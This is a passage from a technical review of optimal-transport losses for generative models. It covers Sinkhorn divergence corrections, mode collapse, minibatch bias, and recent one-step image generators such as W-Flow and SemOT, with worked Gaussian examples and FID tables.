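The correction is exact for a single target, which is the case that matters for a generator, but it can be inexact for a barycenter of several targets. For two equally weighted Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 3, the exact barycenter has standard deviation 2, but the corrected barycenter's rises toward √5, about 2.24, as ε grows.

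Reshetova and colleagues prove that with Gaussian data and a linear generator, the Sinkhorn divergence recovers ordinary principal component analysis, as exact transport does. For data with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and ε = 0.5, a generator with two inputs learns variances of 4 and 1 under the Sinkhorn divergence, but 3.5 and 0.5 under the uncorrected loss.

This does not follow from the theorem of Feydy and colleagues, because a corrected loss guarantees the right answer only if the generator can produce it. A generator with too few inputs cannot make the divergence zero and must omit some directions. By the derivative formula above, omitting a direction of variance v increases the divergence by an amount that rises with v at the rate c/(2v), where c now solves c² + εc = v². This rate is always positive, so omitting the directions with the smallest variance increases the divergence least.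 Reshetova and colleagues note that the agreement with the unregularised solution does not hold in general for other generators and data.

### A collapsed model can get stuck

Suppose every output of the generator sits at the mean of the data, which we take as the origin. The only possible transport plan between a single point and the data pairs the point with all of the data, whose average is the origin. The plan from the point to itself leaves it in place. T_Q and T_P are therefore both zero, so the force is zero and training stops, although the divergence is positive.

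The origin is in fact the worst place for the mass. Adding a little mass at x changes the loss at the rate f(x) − f_P(x), the difference between the potentials of the two plans. With all the generated mass at the origin, this is

$$h(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\varepsilon\log\mathbb E\big[e^{x\cdot y/\varepsilon}\big]-\tfrac12\|x\|^2=-\varepsilon\log\mathbb E\big[e^{x\cdot y/\varepsilon}\big].$$

The data have mean zero, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the exponential is at least 1. Hence h is zero at the origin and negative in every direction in which the data vary. The model is therefore at a maximum of h, where the gradient is zero.

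Moving half of the mass a small distance δ one way and half the other way changes the loss by about

$$-\,\frac{\delta^2v}{2\varepsilon},$$

where v is the data's variance along that direction. Splitting lowered the uncorrected loss only if v exceeded ε. With the correction, splitting lowers it at every ε. The collapsed state is unstable, and any small difference between outputs grows. But outputs that coincide exactly have exactly the same force on them, so as freely moving points they never separate.

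Training can stall in the same way after a partial collapse. Suppose the data are four equally weighted points at the corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±h), and the generator puts half its mass at (−1, 0) and half at (1, 0). The horizontal positions are already correct, and each generated point is matched equally to data above and below it. The force is therefore zero at both points, even though each one represents two modes of the data.

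The published claims about such cases seem to conflict. In March 2026, He and colleagues proved that zero force implies the model equals the data when both distributions have smooth densities on a connected, bounded region and the model's density is positive throughout it. They also proved this for two distinct generated points and two distinct data points of equal weight, but left the question open for three or more points with ε above 0. In May 2026, Han and colleagues stated without any such condition that the force vanishes if and only if the model equals the data, and concluded that the divergence has no spurious stationary points.

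If the force is zero throughout the region, h is constant, so moving mass within the region doesn't change S_ε to first order. Since S_ε is convex, the model is then at the minimum, and the statement by Han and colleagues is correct in this sense. But training stops as soon as the force is zero at the generator's own outputs. This guarantees zero force throughout the region if the outputs fill it, as He and colleagues require, but not if they lie at a point or on a line or thin surface. The conclusion about stationary points is therefore too strong. A generator with fewer noise inputs than output dimensions can't produce outputs that fill the region.

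Hardion and Lacombe (2026), in *The Wasserstein gradient flow of the Sinkhorn divergence between Gaussian distributions*, answer the question for a Gaussian model that follows the force continuously toward Gaussian data. In the long run, the model's variance along each principal direction of the data is either correct or zero. If the model starts with some variance in every direction, however little, it always converges to the data distribution. If it starts flat, with no variance in some direction, and the data are not flat, it never does, because the force stretches the model smoothly and cannot thicken a flat distribution.

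They also simulated training in the plane, with the model and the data each confined to a line. The model shrank to a point at the mean when the lines were exactly perpendicular, but it reached the data when they turned its line slightly. Training therefore stalls completely only under a symmetry that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have. A nearly flat model can still be slow to recover, because the force that restores its thickness starts out very small.

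### Narrow directions recover slowly

The same analysis gives the speed of recovery. With cost ½‖x−y‖², if the model and the data share principal directions, the model's variance b along a direction where the data have variance v follows

$$\frac{db}{dt}=2\Big(\sqrt{bv+\varepsilon^2/4}-\sqrt{b^2+\varepsilon^2/4}\Big).$$

Near the correct value, the error in b shrinks at the rate v/√(v² + ε²/4). The error in the mean shrinks at the rate 1.

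| Data variance divided by ε | Speed of approach, relative to the mean |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The corrected loss has the right minimum, but it is almost flat along directions where the data's variance is much smaller than ε. For large ε, the penalty for a wrong variance is only about (b − v)²/4ε, where b is the model's variance and v is the data's. With v = 1 and ε = 10, a model collapsed to the data's mean has a divergence of 0.025, while one with the right variance but a mean off by one standard deviation has 0.5. Training is therefore slow along these directions, and one whose variance is a hundredth of ε takes about fifty times as long to settle as the mean does.

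These speeds describe points that move freely, and an optimiser such as Adam rescales its steps. They still suggest that a very large ε can leave fine detail wrong when training ends, even though the theorem allows any ε. Whether the detail is too narrow or too wide depends on where the model started. In Hardion and Lacombe's simulations, convergence was generally slower with larger ε.

Data that are perfectly flat in some direction (v = 0) are harder still. The model's remaining variance in that direction falls only as ε/(2t) at late times t, so halving it means doubling the training time. Hardion and Lacombe looked for the same effect in non-Gaussian data, using a neural generator and a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. They set ε to a twentieth of the data's average variance per dimension. The generator approached the sheet slowly when trained in three dimensions,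 but quickly reached the lowest divergence measurable with 1,000 samples when trained on the sheet's own two coordinates. Changing the network's size made no difference. They take this as a reason to train on a compressed representation of the data with roughly the right number of dimensions.

### Using less entropy

The other remedies do not correct the loss. For Gaussian data with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and a generator with three inputs, they compare as follows.

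| Method | Variances learned | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| OT_ε, ε = 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5, 0 | Shrinkage |
| OT_ε, ε = 0.05 | 3.95, 0.95, 0.20 | About ten times as many Sinkhorn rounds |
| OT_ε, ε = 0.5, noise added to the output | 4, 1, 0.5 | Blurring of narrow directions |
| Proximal-point solver, many steps | 4, 1, 0.25 | Errors of exact transport on batches |
| Sinkhorn divergence, ε = 0.5 | 4, 1, 0.25 | A second plan at every step |

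The simplest way to reduce the shrinkage is to use a smaller ε. Each direction loses a variance of ε, so keeping 99% of the variance along the narrowest important direction requires ε to be a hundredth of that variance. Sinkhorn's algorithm then needs many more rounds, mostly because of the widest directions, where ε is smallest relative to the spread.

A decreasing schedule starts with a large ε and lowers it. Within one transport problem, the potentials found at one ε are a good starting point for the next. When ε is lowered over a whole training run, the loss has useful gradients early on. The final ε then determines the final shrinkage, provided training continues long enough for the model to expand again. If the initial ε is so large that the model collapses, it may expand slowly, because outputs that nearly coincide receive nearly the same gradient.

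The proximal-point solver of Xie and colleagues builds a decreasing ε into the algorithm. The usual penalty measures how far the plan is from the independent plan. Theirs measures how far it is from the previous plan:

$$\pi^{(t+1)}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2\,d\pi+\beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(t)}).$$

This penalty disappears once the plan stops changing, so it does not move the final answer away from the exact one. The program works as follows:

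1. It starts from the independent plan.
2. It multiplies every entry π_ij of the current plan by exp(−C_ij/β), where C_ij is the transport cost.
3. It rescales the rows and then the columns, as in one round of Sinkhorn's algorithm.
4. It returns to step 2 with the result as the new current plan.

After t passes, the exponentials have multiplied to exp(−tC_ij/β), and the rescalings have contributed only a factor for each row and each column. That is the form of an entropic plan with

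$$\varepsilon=\beta/t.$$

If the row and column sums are correct, it is exactly that plan. With β = 1, a hundred passes reach ε = 0.01 without having to compute exp(−C_ij/0.01) directly.

For two identical distributions, each with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and β = 0.5, the share of mass wrongly moved from one point to the other after t passes is 1/(1 + e^t). This is 27% after one pass, 12% after two and 0.7% after five.

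Xie and colleagues prove that the transport cost converges to the exact minimum at a geometric rate if the program solves each step completely. With incomplete steps, the proof needs conditions on the errors that they say are hard to verify in practice. They still recommend a single rescaling per pass, which converged over a wide range of β in their tests and takes about as long as Sinkhorn's algorithm. β affects the speed but not the solution, so it needs less tuning than ε. Stopping early gives an entropic plan.

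An exact solver removes the entropic shrinkage but loses the smoother gradients and smaller batch error that entropy provides. Minimising an exact cost between small batches also biases training toward narrow models.

### Adding the missing noise

The last remedy leaves the training unchanged. According to Rigollet and Weed's theorem, the distribution that minimises OT_ε is the one closest to the data in KL divergence after blurring with Gaussian noise of variance ε. One can therefore do the blurring when sampling, by outputting

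$$g_\theta(z)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi$$

in place of g_θ(z), where ξ is a fresh list of standard Gaussian numbers. This costs almost nothing, and it is exactly right when the data really are some distribution plus noise of variance ε.

Otherwise it replaces shrinkage with blurring. The third direction in the table has variance 0.25, but the generator learns none of it and the noise adds 0.5, twice the correct amount. With data at −1 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the generator learns points at ±0.958, and adding the noise raises the variance to 1.42, compared with 1 for the data. At ε = 1 the generator outputs only the mean. The noise restores the variance to 1, but the samples form a single Gaussian peak centred at 0, where there are no data.

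For images, this is the same pixel noise that likelihood training adds and that papers left out of the pictures they showed. Leaving it out here brings back the narrower distribution that the noise was meant to correct.

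## Can small batches cause the same shrinkage without entropy?

A generator trained with an exact solver, which has no entropy penalty, can still come out narrower than the data. The solver compares only m generated points with m data points at a time, so training minimises the average cost between batches. The generator that minimises this average can differ from the one that minimises the cost between the full distributions.

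### Averaging over batches splits the mass

Suppose the data are three equally weighted points at −1, 0 and 1, and the generated points are in the same places. The exact plan between the full sets moves nothing. Now suppose we draw two of the three points on each side at random and match the lower with the lower and the higher with the higher, as the best plan on a line does. Averaged over all nine pairs of batches, the mass from each generated point is distributed as follows.

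| Generated point | Share to −1 | Share to 0 | Share to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The gradient for each point is again the point minus the average of its partners, so gradient descent pulls the outer points inward. On a line, the plan between two batches depends only on the order of the points, so the shares stay the same as the points move. The points stop at −2/3, 0 and 2/3, where they have 44% of the data's variance.

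Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* that the averaged plan is a valid transport plan, with the right row and column sums. In their examples, it spread mass more widely as the batches got smaller, much as an entropic plan does when ε rises. Because the plan is valid, the covariance argument applies unchanged, so the generated distribution is again too narrow. With m = 1, each generated point is paired with a random data point, which gives the same independent plan as infinite ε, and the generator collapses to the mean.

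### A Gaussian on a line

Let the data be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let the generator multiply standard Gaussian noise by σ. The best plan between two batches sorts both and matches the i-th smallest point of one with the i-th smallest of the other. Write a_i for the average value of the i-th smallest of m standard Gaussian numbers. The batches are independent, so the average product of two matched points is σs·a_i², and the average cost is

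$$\tfrac12(\sigma^2+s^2)-\sigma s\,\rho_m,\qquad \rho_m=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i^2.$$

This is lowest at σ = ρ_m·s. For m = 2 the averages are −0.564 and 0.564, so ρ_2 is 0.318. The last column of the table gives the ε at which the uncorrected entropic cost would produce the same variance with unlimited batches and s = 1.

| Batch size m | ρ_m | Share of variance kept | ε with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
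| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 or more |
| 2 | 0.318 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 78% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 95% | 0.05 |

As m grows, ρ_m tends to 1 and the bias disappears. The same calculation explains why Montavon and colleagues, using two samples of 100 points, found that the transport cost favoured a model that was too narrow even without an entropy penalty.

A generator that can move every point freely also learns the wrong shape. With m = 2, a generated point is paired with the larger of two data points if it is the larger generated point in its batch, and with the smaller one otherwise. Its average partner therefore rises linearly with its rank, and the learned distribution is uniform between −0.564s and 0.564s. With m = 10, no output lies more than 1.54 standard deviations from the mean, because that is how far above the mean the largest of ten draws lies on average.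 About 12% of the data lie further out.

Entropic regularisation reduces a Gaussian's variance by ε, provided the variance is at least ε to begin with. In one dimension, small batches instead reduce the variance by the same proportion regardless of the spread. In several dimensions, the widest directions contribute most to the squared distances, so they largely determine which points are matched. Along a narrow direction, the matching is then nearly random, and almost all the variance can be lost.

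### Why high dimension makes it worse

In high dimensions, a small batch rarely contains a close match for any given point. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the generator outputs σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. Expanding the square as before shows that the best σ is the average inner product between z and its matched data point y, divided by d.

For a fixed z, the inner products with the m data points are Gaussian numbers with standard deviation ‖z‖, and the largest of m such numbers is on average at most ‖z‖√(2 ln m). No matching can give every point more than its best partner, and ‖z‖ averages at most √d, so

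$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

The correct σ is 1. In 100 dimensions, a batch of 200 gives at most 0.33, and in 1,000 dimensions, a batch of 4,096 gives at most 0.13. Reaching 0.9 in 100 dimensions would take at least 4×10¹⁷ points per batch.

Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so this example is pessimistic for them. Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, use a bound on how well the barycentric projection from batches of N points estimates the exact transport map. Its mean squared error falls at least as fast as

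$$N^{-\frac{s+2}{2(d+s+2)}}$$

up to a logarithm, where d is now the intrinsic dimension of the data and s, at most 2, measures the smoothness of the densities. At s = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many points if d is 10 and 2⁵² times as many if d is 100. Van Assel and colleagues therefore match images by the features of a pretrained network, which discard much of the fine detail and so have a lower intrinsic dimension.

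The experiments of Fatras and colleagues are consistent with this. On eight Gaussians in the plane, a small generator trained on exact transport between batches of 100 did better than Wasserstein GANs of the same design. They also transferred colours between two photographs, each with over 900,000 pixels, treating each pixel as a point in three-dimensional colour space. Batches of 10 lost much of the variety of colours, while batches of 1,000 kept it. In a third test, they matched handwritten digits from two collections and measured how much mass went to the same digit. Very small batches did badly, and averaging over many more of them did not help. More batches reduce the noise in the average plan, but the average still depends on the batch size m.

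### Are the gradients biased?

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, had found the problem in a simpler setting. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the model is a coin with an adjustable probability θ of heads. The Wasserstein distance between the two coins is |θ − 0.6|. Training on batches of m tosses minimises |θ − h| instead, where h is the share of heads in the batch. The average of this loss over batches is lowest when θ is the median of h, but the correct answer is the mean, 0.6.

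With six tosses per batch, training settles at θ = 2/3. With one toss, it settles at θ = 1, a coin that always lands heads. If the true probability of heads is 0.9, training settles at θ = 1 even with five tosses per batch. This example uses the model's exact distribution, not samples from it, so sampling the data alone is enough to cause the bias.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that for every batch size, some pair of coins gives an average gradient that is wrong by at least 0.27, when the true gradient has size 1. The pair depends on the batch size. They also show that for a fixed pair of distributions on a line, under mild conditions, the sample gradient of W1 converges to the true one as the batch grows.

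They proposed the energy distance instead. It averages distances between pairs of points, so an estimate from a batch of any size is correct on average. Genevay and colleagues replied that this does not remove the bias of transport estimates in high dimension, because the energy distance is a different distance. That is true for estimating W1 or W2. But a generator that can reproduce the data has the same best solution under either distance, so for training the objection concerns how useful the gradients are before it gets there.

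Bellemare and colleagues also trained two GANs to complete the right half of a face from the left half. The gradient-penalty Wasserstein GAN gave nearly the same completion every time, while their energy-distance GAN varied hair, accessories and background. They suggested that biased gradients explained the difference. *Demystifying MMD GANs* later showed that a Wasserstein GAN's gradient estimates are unbiased for a given critic, and that the bias enters when the critic learns from samples. The coin example therefore describes a Wasserstein GAN only indirectly.

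Fatras and colleagues proved that, for the entropic cost and the Sinkhorn divergence, a batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average batch cost. This is compatible with the result of Bellemare and colleagues, which is that a batch gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of the full distance. Stochastic gradient descent therefore moves toward the minimum of the average batch cost, which in the Gaussian example is at σ = ρ_m·s.

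### Subtracting the cost between independent batches

The remedy resembles the Sinkhorn divergence. Draw two independent batches from the generator and compute the exact transport cost between them. In the Gaussian example, this averages σ²(1 − ρ_m), and two independent batches of data give s²(1 − ρ_m). Subtracting half of each from the cost between model and data leaves

$$\tfrac12(\sigma^2+s^2)-\sigma s\rho_m-\tfrac12(1-\rho_m)(\sigma^2+s^2)=\tfrac12\rho_m(\sigma-s)^2.$$

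This has its minimum at σ = s for every batch size m above 1. With m = 1 it is zero for every σ, so it gives no information about spread.

Salimans, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving GANs Using Optimal Transport*, used twice this quantity as the loss of an image generator, OT-GAN. They reached it by treating a whole batch as a single data item. Write W(X, Y) for the entropic transport cost between a batch X of real images and a batch Y of generated ones. The energy distance between the two distributions of batches is then

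$$2\,\mathbb E[W(X,Y)]-\mathbb E[W(X,X')]-\mathbb E[W(Y,Y')],$$

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent batches. Every term is an average over independent batches, so the gradients have no sampling bias.

They tested the loss on eight Gaussians arranged in a circle. After 15,000 steps they froze the learned cost function and trained the generator for another 25,000. The generator still covered all eight modes, whereas an ordinary GAN collapsed to three when its discriminator was frozen in the same way.

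A fixed cost such as the distance between pixels performed poorly. Salimans and colleagues explain that in high dimension many bad distributions have a loss so close to zero that distinguishing them from the data would take an enormous sample. The Gaussian formula has the same weakness. Its minimum is in the right place, but the penalty for a wrong σ is multiplied by ρ_m, which is small when the batch is small for the dimension. OT-GAN therefore trains a second network to produce features in which the generated and data distributions are easier to tell apart.

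The loss is an energy distance, so it may be zero for unequal distributions unless the distance inside it has a property called strong negative type. Not every metric has this property, and the entropic cost is not even a metric, because the cost between a batch and itself is above zero. Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* and use an exact Wasserstein distance or a Sinkhorn divergence inside the loss instead. They describe the result of training without the subtraction as a shrunk version of the target.

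Their corrected loss is zero when the two distributions are equal, but it can be negative when they differ, which means that a wrong distribution can get a lower loss than the right one. They found this using W2, with eight points evenly spaced on a circle and a rotated copy of those points as the target. They found no negative values with W1. In their applications the corrected loss was always positive and worked better than the uncorrected one.

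### One batch or two

The self-cost works as a correction only if the two batches are different. Genevay and colleagues computed it between a batch and itself in 2017, which takes less computation. With exact transport, every point then matches itself, so the self-cost is zero. Subtracting it changes nothing, and the Gaussian generator again learns ρ_m·s.

A small entropy penalty gives nearly the same result. If the points in a generated batch are far apart compared with √ε, almost all of each point's mass stays on the point itself, so the average of the generated points it is matched with is almost exactly its own position. The outward push that the Sinkhorn divergence should supply then nearly vanishes, leaving only the pull toward the batch of data. This may also have contributed to the poor CIFAR-10 scores that Genevay and colleagues got at small ε.

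In 2026, Han and colleagues trained generators on a two-dimensional Gaussian. The generator trained with a single batch for the self-term missed the tails, while the one trained with two independent batches recovered them. They then trained a one-step generator with about 130 million parameters on 256-by-256 ImageNet images for 100 epochs, matching images in the feature space of a pretrained network with ε = 0.05.

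| Self-term computed from | FID |
|---|---|
| One batch | 17.57 |
| One batch, with self-matches forbidden | 7.45 |
| Two independent batches | 7.08 |

The runs differ only in the self-term, so the gap in FID between 17.57 and 7.08 comes from points matching themselves. FID alone does not show how much of that gap is due to lost variety, though the Gaussian test suggests that some of it is.

Forbidding self-matches, also called masking the diagonal, recovers most of the gain without a second batch. It isn't guaranteed to be right on average, because each point's partners still come from its own batch. With exact transport and batches of two, each point can only match the other, so the self-cost in the Gaussian example averages σ² instead of the 0.68σ² that two independent batches would give. Subtracting half of this self-cost cancels the σ² term in the loss, so the loss keeps falling as σ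 grows and the model widens without limit. At the batch sizes used for images, the error was evidently much smaller.

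## Do recent one-step generators trained with transport losses cover their data?

The generator in that last comparison belongs to a family of image models that appeared in 2026. Like a GAN, each of them turns noise into a picture in one pass through a network, but it trains without a critic. The training program computes a force on every generated sample, from a transport plan or something close to one, and the network learns to move its outputs in the direction of that force. The pictures score very well, but researchers have done much less to test whether the models produce every kind of picture in the data.

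### Move the samples, then train on the result

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, introduced the recipe in February. One training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of noise vectors z_i, generates the samples x_i = g_θ(z_i), and draws a batch of real examples.
2. For each generated sample it computes a force V(x_i), which pulls the sample toward real examples and pushes it away from other generated ones.
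3. It moves the sample to x_i + V(x_i) and freezes the new position, so that the optimiser treats it as a constant.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared distance between g_θ(z_i) and the frozen position.

The squared distance in step 4 equals ‖V(x_i)‖², since the sample and its target differ by V. Its gradient with respect to the sample is −2V, so the step backpropagates the force V through the network. If V is the force T_Q − T_P of the Sinkhorn divergence, the recipe is ordinary gradient descent on that divergence, apart from the step size.

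Deng and colleagues use a simpler force. They give each real example y_j a weight that falls with its distance from x,

$$w_j(x)=\frac{e^{-\|x-y_j\|/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-\|x-y_l\|/\tau}},$$

and compute the weighted average of the real examples. They do the same for the generated batch and subtract the second average from the first. The temperature τ sets how far a sample can "see". Swapping the two batches flips the sign of V, so the force is zero when the two distributions are equal.

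The weights attached to each generated sample sum to 1, but nothing controls how much weight a real example receives in total. When the exponent uses squared distance, these weights are, as He and colleagues point out, what Sinkhorn's algorithm gives if it stops after its first rescaling of the rows. In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues also normalise the columns and take the geometric mean of the two results, which brings the weights closer to a proper transport plan. This lowered the FID of a test model on ImageNet from 8.92 to 8.46.

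The balance between pull and push matters far more. With the same test model, multiplying the pull by 1.5 raised the FID to 41, and multiplying the push by 1.5 raised it to 46. Using the pull alone gave an FID of 177. Without the push, each sample moves toward the nearest dense region of the data, and nearby samples move toward the same region.

The full-size model reached an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, against 1.94 for the best of the adversarial one-pass models described earlier. It computes its forces on features from a pretrained image network, and Deng and colleagues could not make the method work on ImageNet without one.

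### Collapse at low temperature

Entropic shrinkage gets worse as ε rises. Kernel forces like these have the opposite weakness and fail when the temperature is too low.

In this example, half the data points are at −1 and half at 1, as in the earlier data set, and both generated samples in a batch are near 1, at 0.9 and 1.1. The example uses the squared-distance kernel e^(−‖x−y‖²/2ε) with ε = 0.1 to make the two methods comparable.

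| Sample | Force with row-normalised kernels | Force with Sinkhorn plans |
|---|---|---|
| At 0.9 | 0.01 | −1.75 |
| At 1.1 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

With kernels, the sample at 0.9 gives the data point at −1 a weight of about one part in 66 million. The data at 1 pulls the sample by 0.10 and the neighbouring sample pushes it away by 0.09, which leaves a net pull of 0.01 toward 1. Both samples slowly move to 1 and stay there, so the model never produces the half of the data at −1.

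A Sinkhorn plan must send half of the generated mass to the point at −1, however far away that point is. It sends 88% of the nearer sample's mass there, so that sample moves left. After one full step the samples are at −0.85 and 0.85, and after the next they are at −1 and 1.

He and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of repulsion. At a low temperature, each sample is matched almost entirely with itself, as in the single-batch self-term in the previous section, so only the pull toward the data remains.

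This is only part of the explanation. The single-batch Sinkhorn run on ImageNet had the same weakness, but its FID was 17.57, compared with 177 for the pull-only kernel model, with a network of the same size trained for as long. The difference comes from the column sums, which require every real example in the batch to receive its share of mass, so some generated sample is always pulled toward it.

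Deng and colleagues avoid the first problem by leaving each sample out of the batch that pushes on it. In the example, this changes the forces to −0.1 and 0.1, so the two samples move apart. The data at −1 still exerts no force on them until one happens to move close to it. *CoDrift* (2026) applies this version of the method to reinforcement learning from recorded data, and *DriftWAM* (2026) applies it to models that predict video and actions.

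### Testing the collapse

He and colleagues compared kernel forces with full Sinkhorn plans on a target of eight Gaussians in a ring, training a small network for 5,000 steps with batches of 500. At τ = 0.1, the generator trained with the row-normalised force collapsed to a single cluster, and its squared W2 distance to the data was between 7 and 8. The geometric-mean version did somewhat better but was unstable. With Sinkhorn plans, the generator covered all eight clusters and the squared distance was below 1. On a checkerboard, whose squares lie close together, all three methods did about equally well.

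The second test used handwritten digits, which an autoencoder compressed to six numbers each. The generator received the digit to draw, and a classifier checked whether it had drawn that digit. In the third test, the generator produced 512-number codes for faces from six groups defined by age and sex, and a fixed decoder turned the codes into pictures. The table gives the temperatures as printed.

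| Test | τ | Kernel force (geometric mean) | Sinkhorn plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 0.005 | 10% | 100% |
| | 0.05 | 10% | 100% |
| | 0.1 | 95% | 100% |
| Digits, squared W2 to data | 0.005 | 73.2 | 8.6 |
| | 0.05 | 79.7 | 6.9 |
| | 0.1 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Faces, FID | 0.1 | 187.7 | 37.1 |
| | 1 | 146.3 | 33.7 |
| | 10 | 45.3 | 33.9 |

The kernel model's accuracy was about 10% at all seven temperatures up to 0.05, which is what a generator gets if it ignores the requested digit. At the five lowest temperatures, its squared distance to the data was the same to within 0.01. These generators had probably all reached the same useless output or barely changed during training, because five runs that had each settled on a different digit would be unlikely to agree so closely.

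These temperatures were extremely low for the data. The collapsed models' squared distance to the data was more than a thousand times τ, so the kernel weights carried very little information about anything but the nearest point. Deng and colleagues guard against this by measuring distances in units of the batch's average distance and adding up the forces from three temperatures, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2. On ImageNet, using only one of these temperatures gave FIDs of 10.62, 8.67 and 8.96 respectively, so the choice matters only moderately within this range. He and colleagues show that the kernel force is fragile when the temperature doesn't suit the data, but a carefully scaled kernel model may still cover its data well.

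The Sinkhorn model's perfect accuracy doesn't show that it covers the data, because a generator that drew only the most typical 4s would also be classified correctly. At τ = 0.1, the kernel model had lower accuracy but was closer to the data in W2. One possible reason is that He and colleagues compute the self-term from the same batch without masking it. Han and colleagues found that this estimate loses the tails of a Gaussian, and it would narrow each class of digits without making the digits harder to recognise.

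### Full plans on ImageNet

In May, Han and colleagues scaled up the Sinkhorn version and called it W-Flow. They used the same networks and pretrained features as Deng and colleagues, but computed both averages from Sinkhorn plans, with two independent batches of generated samples for the self-term. To test the effect of the plans, they trained the same 133-million-parameter generator for 100 epochs with four kinds of force.

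| Force | FID after 100 epochs |
|---|---|
| Sinkhorn divergence | 7.29 |
| Kernel force of Deng and colleagues | 8.46 |
| KL divergence | 10.17 |
| Kernel distance (maximum mean discrepancy) | 10.40 |

The KL force is the gradient of the data's log density minus the gradient of the model's. Neither density is known, so Han and colleagues estimate both by placing a small Gaussian on each sample. This again gives a row-normalised kernel force, with squared distance in the exponent. The kernel distance gives the same force without the normalisation. Without it, a sample far from all the data barely moves, because its kernel values with the data are all close to zero.

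The Sinkhorn force was not very sensitive to ε. With a better form of guidance (an extra push toward pictures typical of the requested class), the FID was 7.11 at ε = 0.025, 7.08 at 0.05 and 7.26 at 0.075. This is consistent with the Sinkhorn divergence having its minimum at the data for every ε. But the largest ε tested was only three times the smallest, so the test gives little evidence about much larger or smaller penalties.

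The advantage persisted in longer runs.

| Generator | Parameters | FID, kernel force | FID, W-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 133 million | 1.75 | 1.52 |
| Large | 463 million | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| Extra large | 679 million | not trained | 1.29 |

After 384 epochs, W-Flow matched the results that the kernel models reached after 1,280. The best diffusion model in the same comparison had an FID of 1.13 but needed 100 network passes to generate each image.

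### A minority of child faces

A lower FID could come from sharper pictures, better coverage or both. Han and colleagues tested coverage separately, on data with small groups that a generator might miss. They first used a two-dimensional mixture with six large, tight clusters and two small ones far away. The kernel model's samples gathered on the large clusters, while W-Flow's samples covered all eight.

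They then built a collection of faces, 95% of them of people aged 55 to 100 and 5% of children aged 12 or under. Each generator learned to produce compressed codes for these faces. In a plot of the codes along their two directions of greatest variation, the kernel model left the children's region almost empty, while W-Flow filled it.

We would expect this result from the column sums. If 5% of the real faces in a batch are children, a Sinkhorn plan has to assign them 5% of the generated mass, even if every generated face is old. With kernels, a child's face attracts only generated faces that already resemble it.

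The evidence consists of scatter plots, which show an almost empty region clearly but not whether W-Flow produced 5% children or 2%, or whether its children were as varied as the real ones. Children are also a fairly large minority, at 5%, and their faces differ from old people's about as much as faces can. A group that made up one picture in a thousand would be missing from about 94% of batches of 64 real pictures, and the transport plan can't reserve mass for a group that isn't in the batch.

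### Full plans can collapse too

In June, Van Assel and colleagues reported a generator that covered almost none of its training data, even though it trained on full Sinkhorn plans. In their method, SemOT, the generator produces each picture as a compressed code of 4,096 numbers, and a second, frozen network turns the codes into features. SemOT computes the Sinkhorn plans from distances between these features. The researchers trained the same generator with several feature networks and once with none, using distances between the codes instead.

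The table gives the results on ImageNet. Recall is the score described earlier for R3GAN, and coverage is the share of real pictures with a generated picture in their immediate neighbourhood. Both use features from CLIP, a network not used in training. The last column measures how unstable the matching is. Van Assel and colleagues matched the same generated samples with two independent batches of 128 real pictures, took the mean squared difference between each sample's two average partners, and divided it by the variance of the real features.

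| Features used for matching | FID | Recall | Coverage | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134.56 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.194 |
| Copied from Inception, a classifier | 4.88 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.240 |
| Copied from DINOv3, trained without labels | 3.60 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.191 |
| Masked autoencoder, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.170 |
| Masked autoencoder, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.164 |

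(A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture.)

The first row shows that correct column sums are not enough. They guarantee that every real picture in a batch has a partner, but the partner may be a poor match. If a generated sample is matched with one arbitrary picture in this batch and another in the next, the pulls toward them mostly cancel, and the corrected loss is nearly flat around its minimum, as in the previous section's Gaussian example.

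Van Assel and colleagues think the choice of features matters mainly because it affects how stable the matching is. Among the masked autoencoders, the ranking by instability agrees with the ranking by FID. But instability can't explain the largest gain in the table. It is nearly the same without features (0.194) as with DINOv3 features (0.191), yet the generator trained without features collapsed, while the one trained with DINOv3 features had the best coverage of all.

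In another experiment, they pooled pictures from five ImageNet classes and computed transport plans between generated and real ones. With DINOv3 or masked-autoencoder features, the plans mostly joined pictures of the same class. With raw codes, the plans mixed the classes. The raw-code matches may be about as repeatable from batch to batch, but they pair pictures by things like colour and layout, which suggests that a generator learns little from them about what the pictures show.

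A control experiment supports this reading. Van Assel and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress each raw code to between 16 and 256 numbers. The compressed codes varied in far fewer directions, but the matching was no more stable, and the codes carried no useful information about what the picture showed. Van Assel and colleagues did not train generators on these codes, so the claim that such generators would fail remains a prediction.

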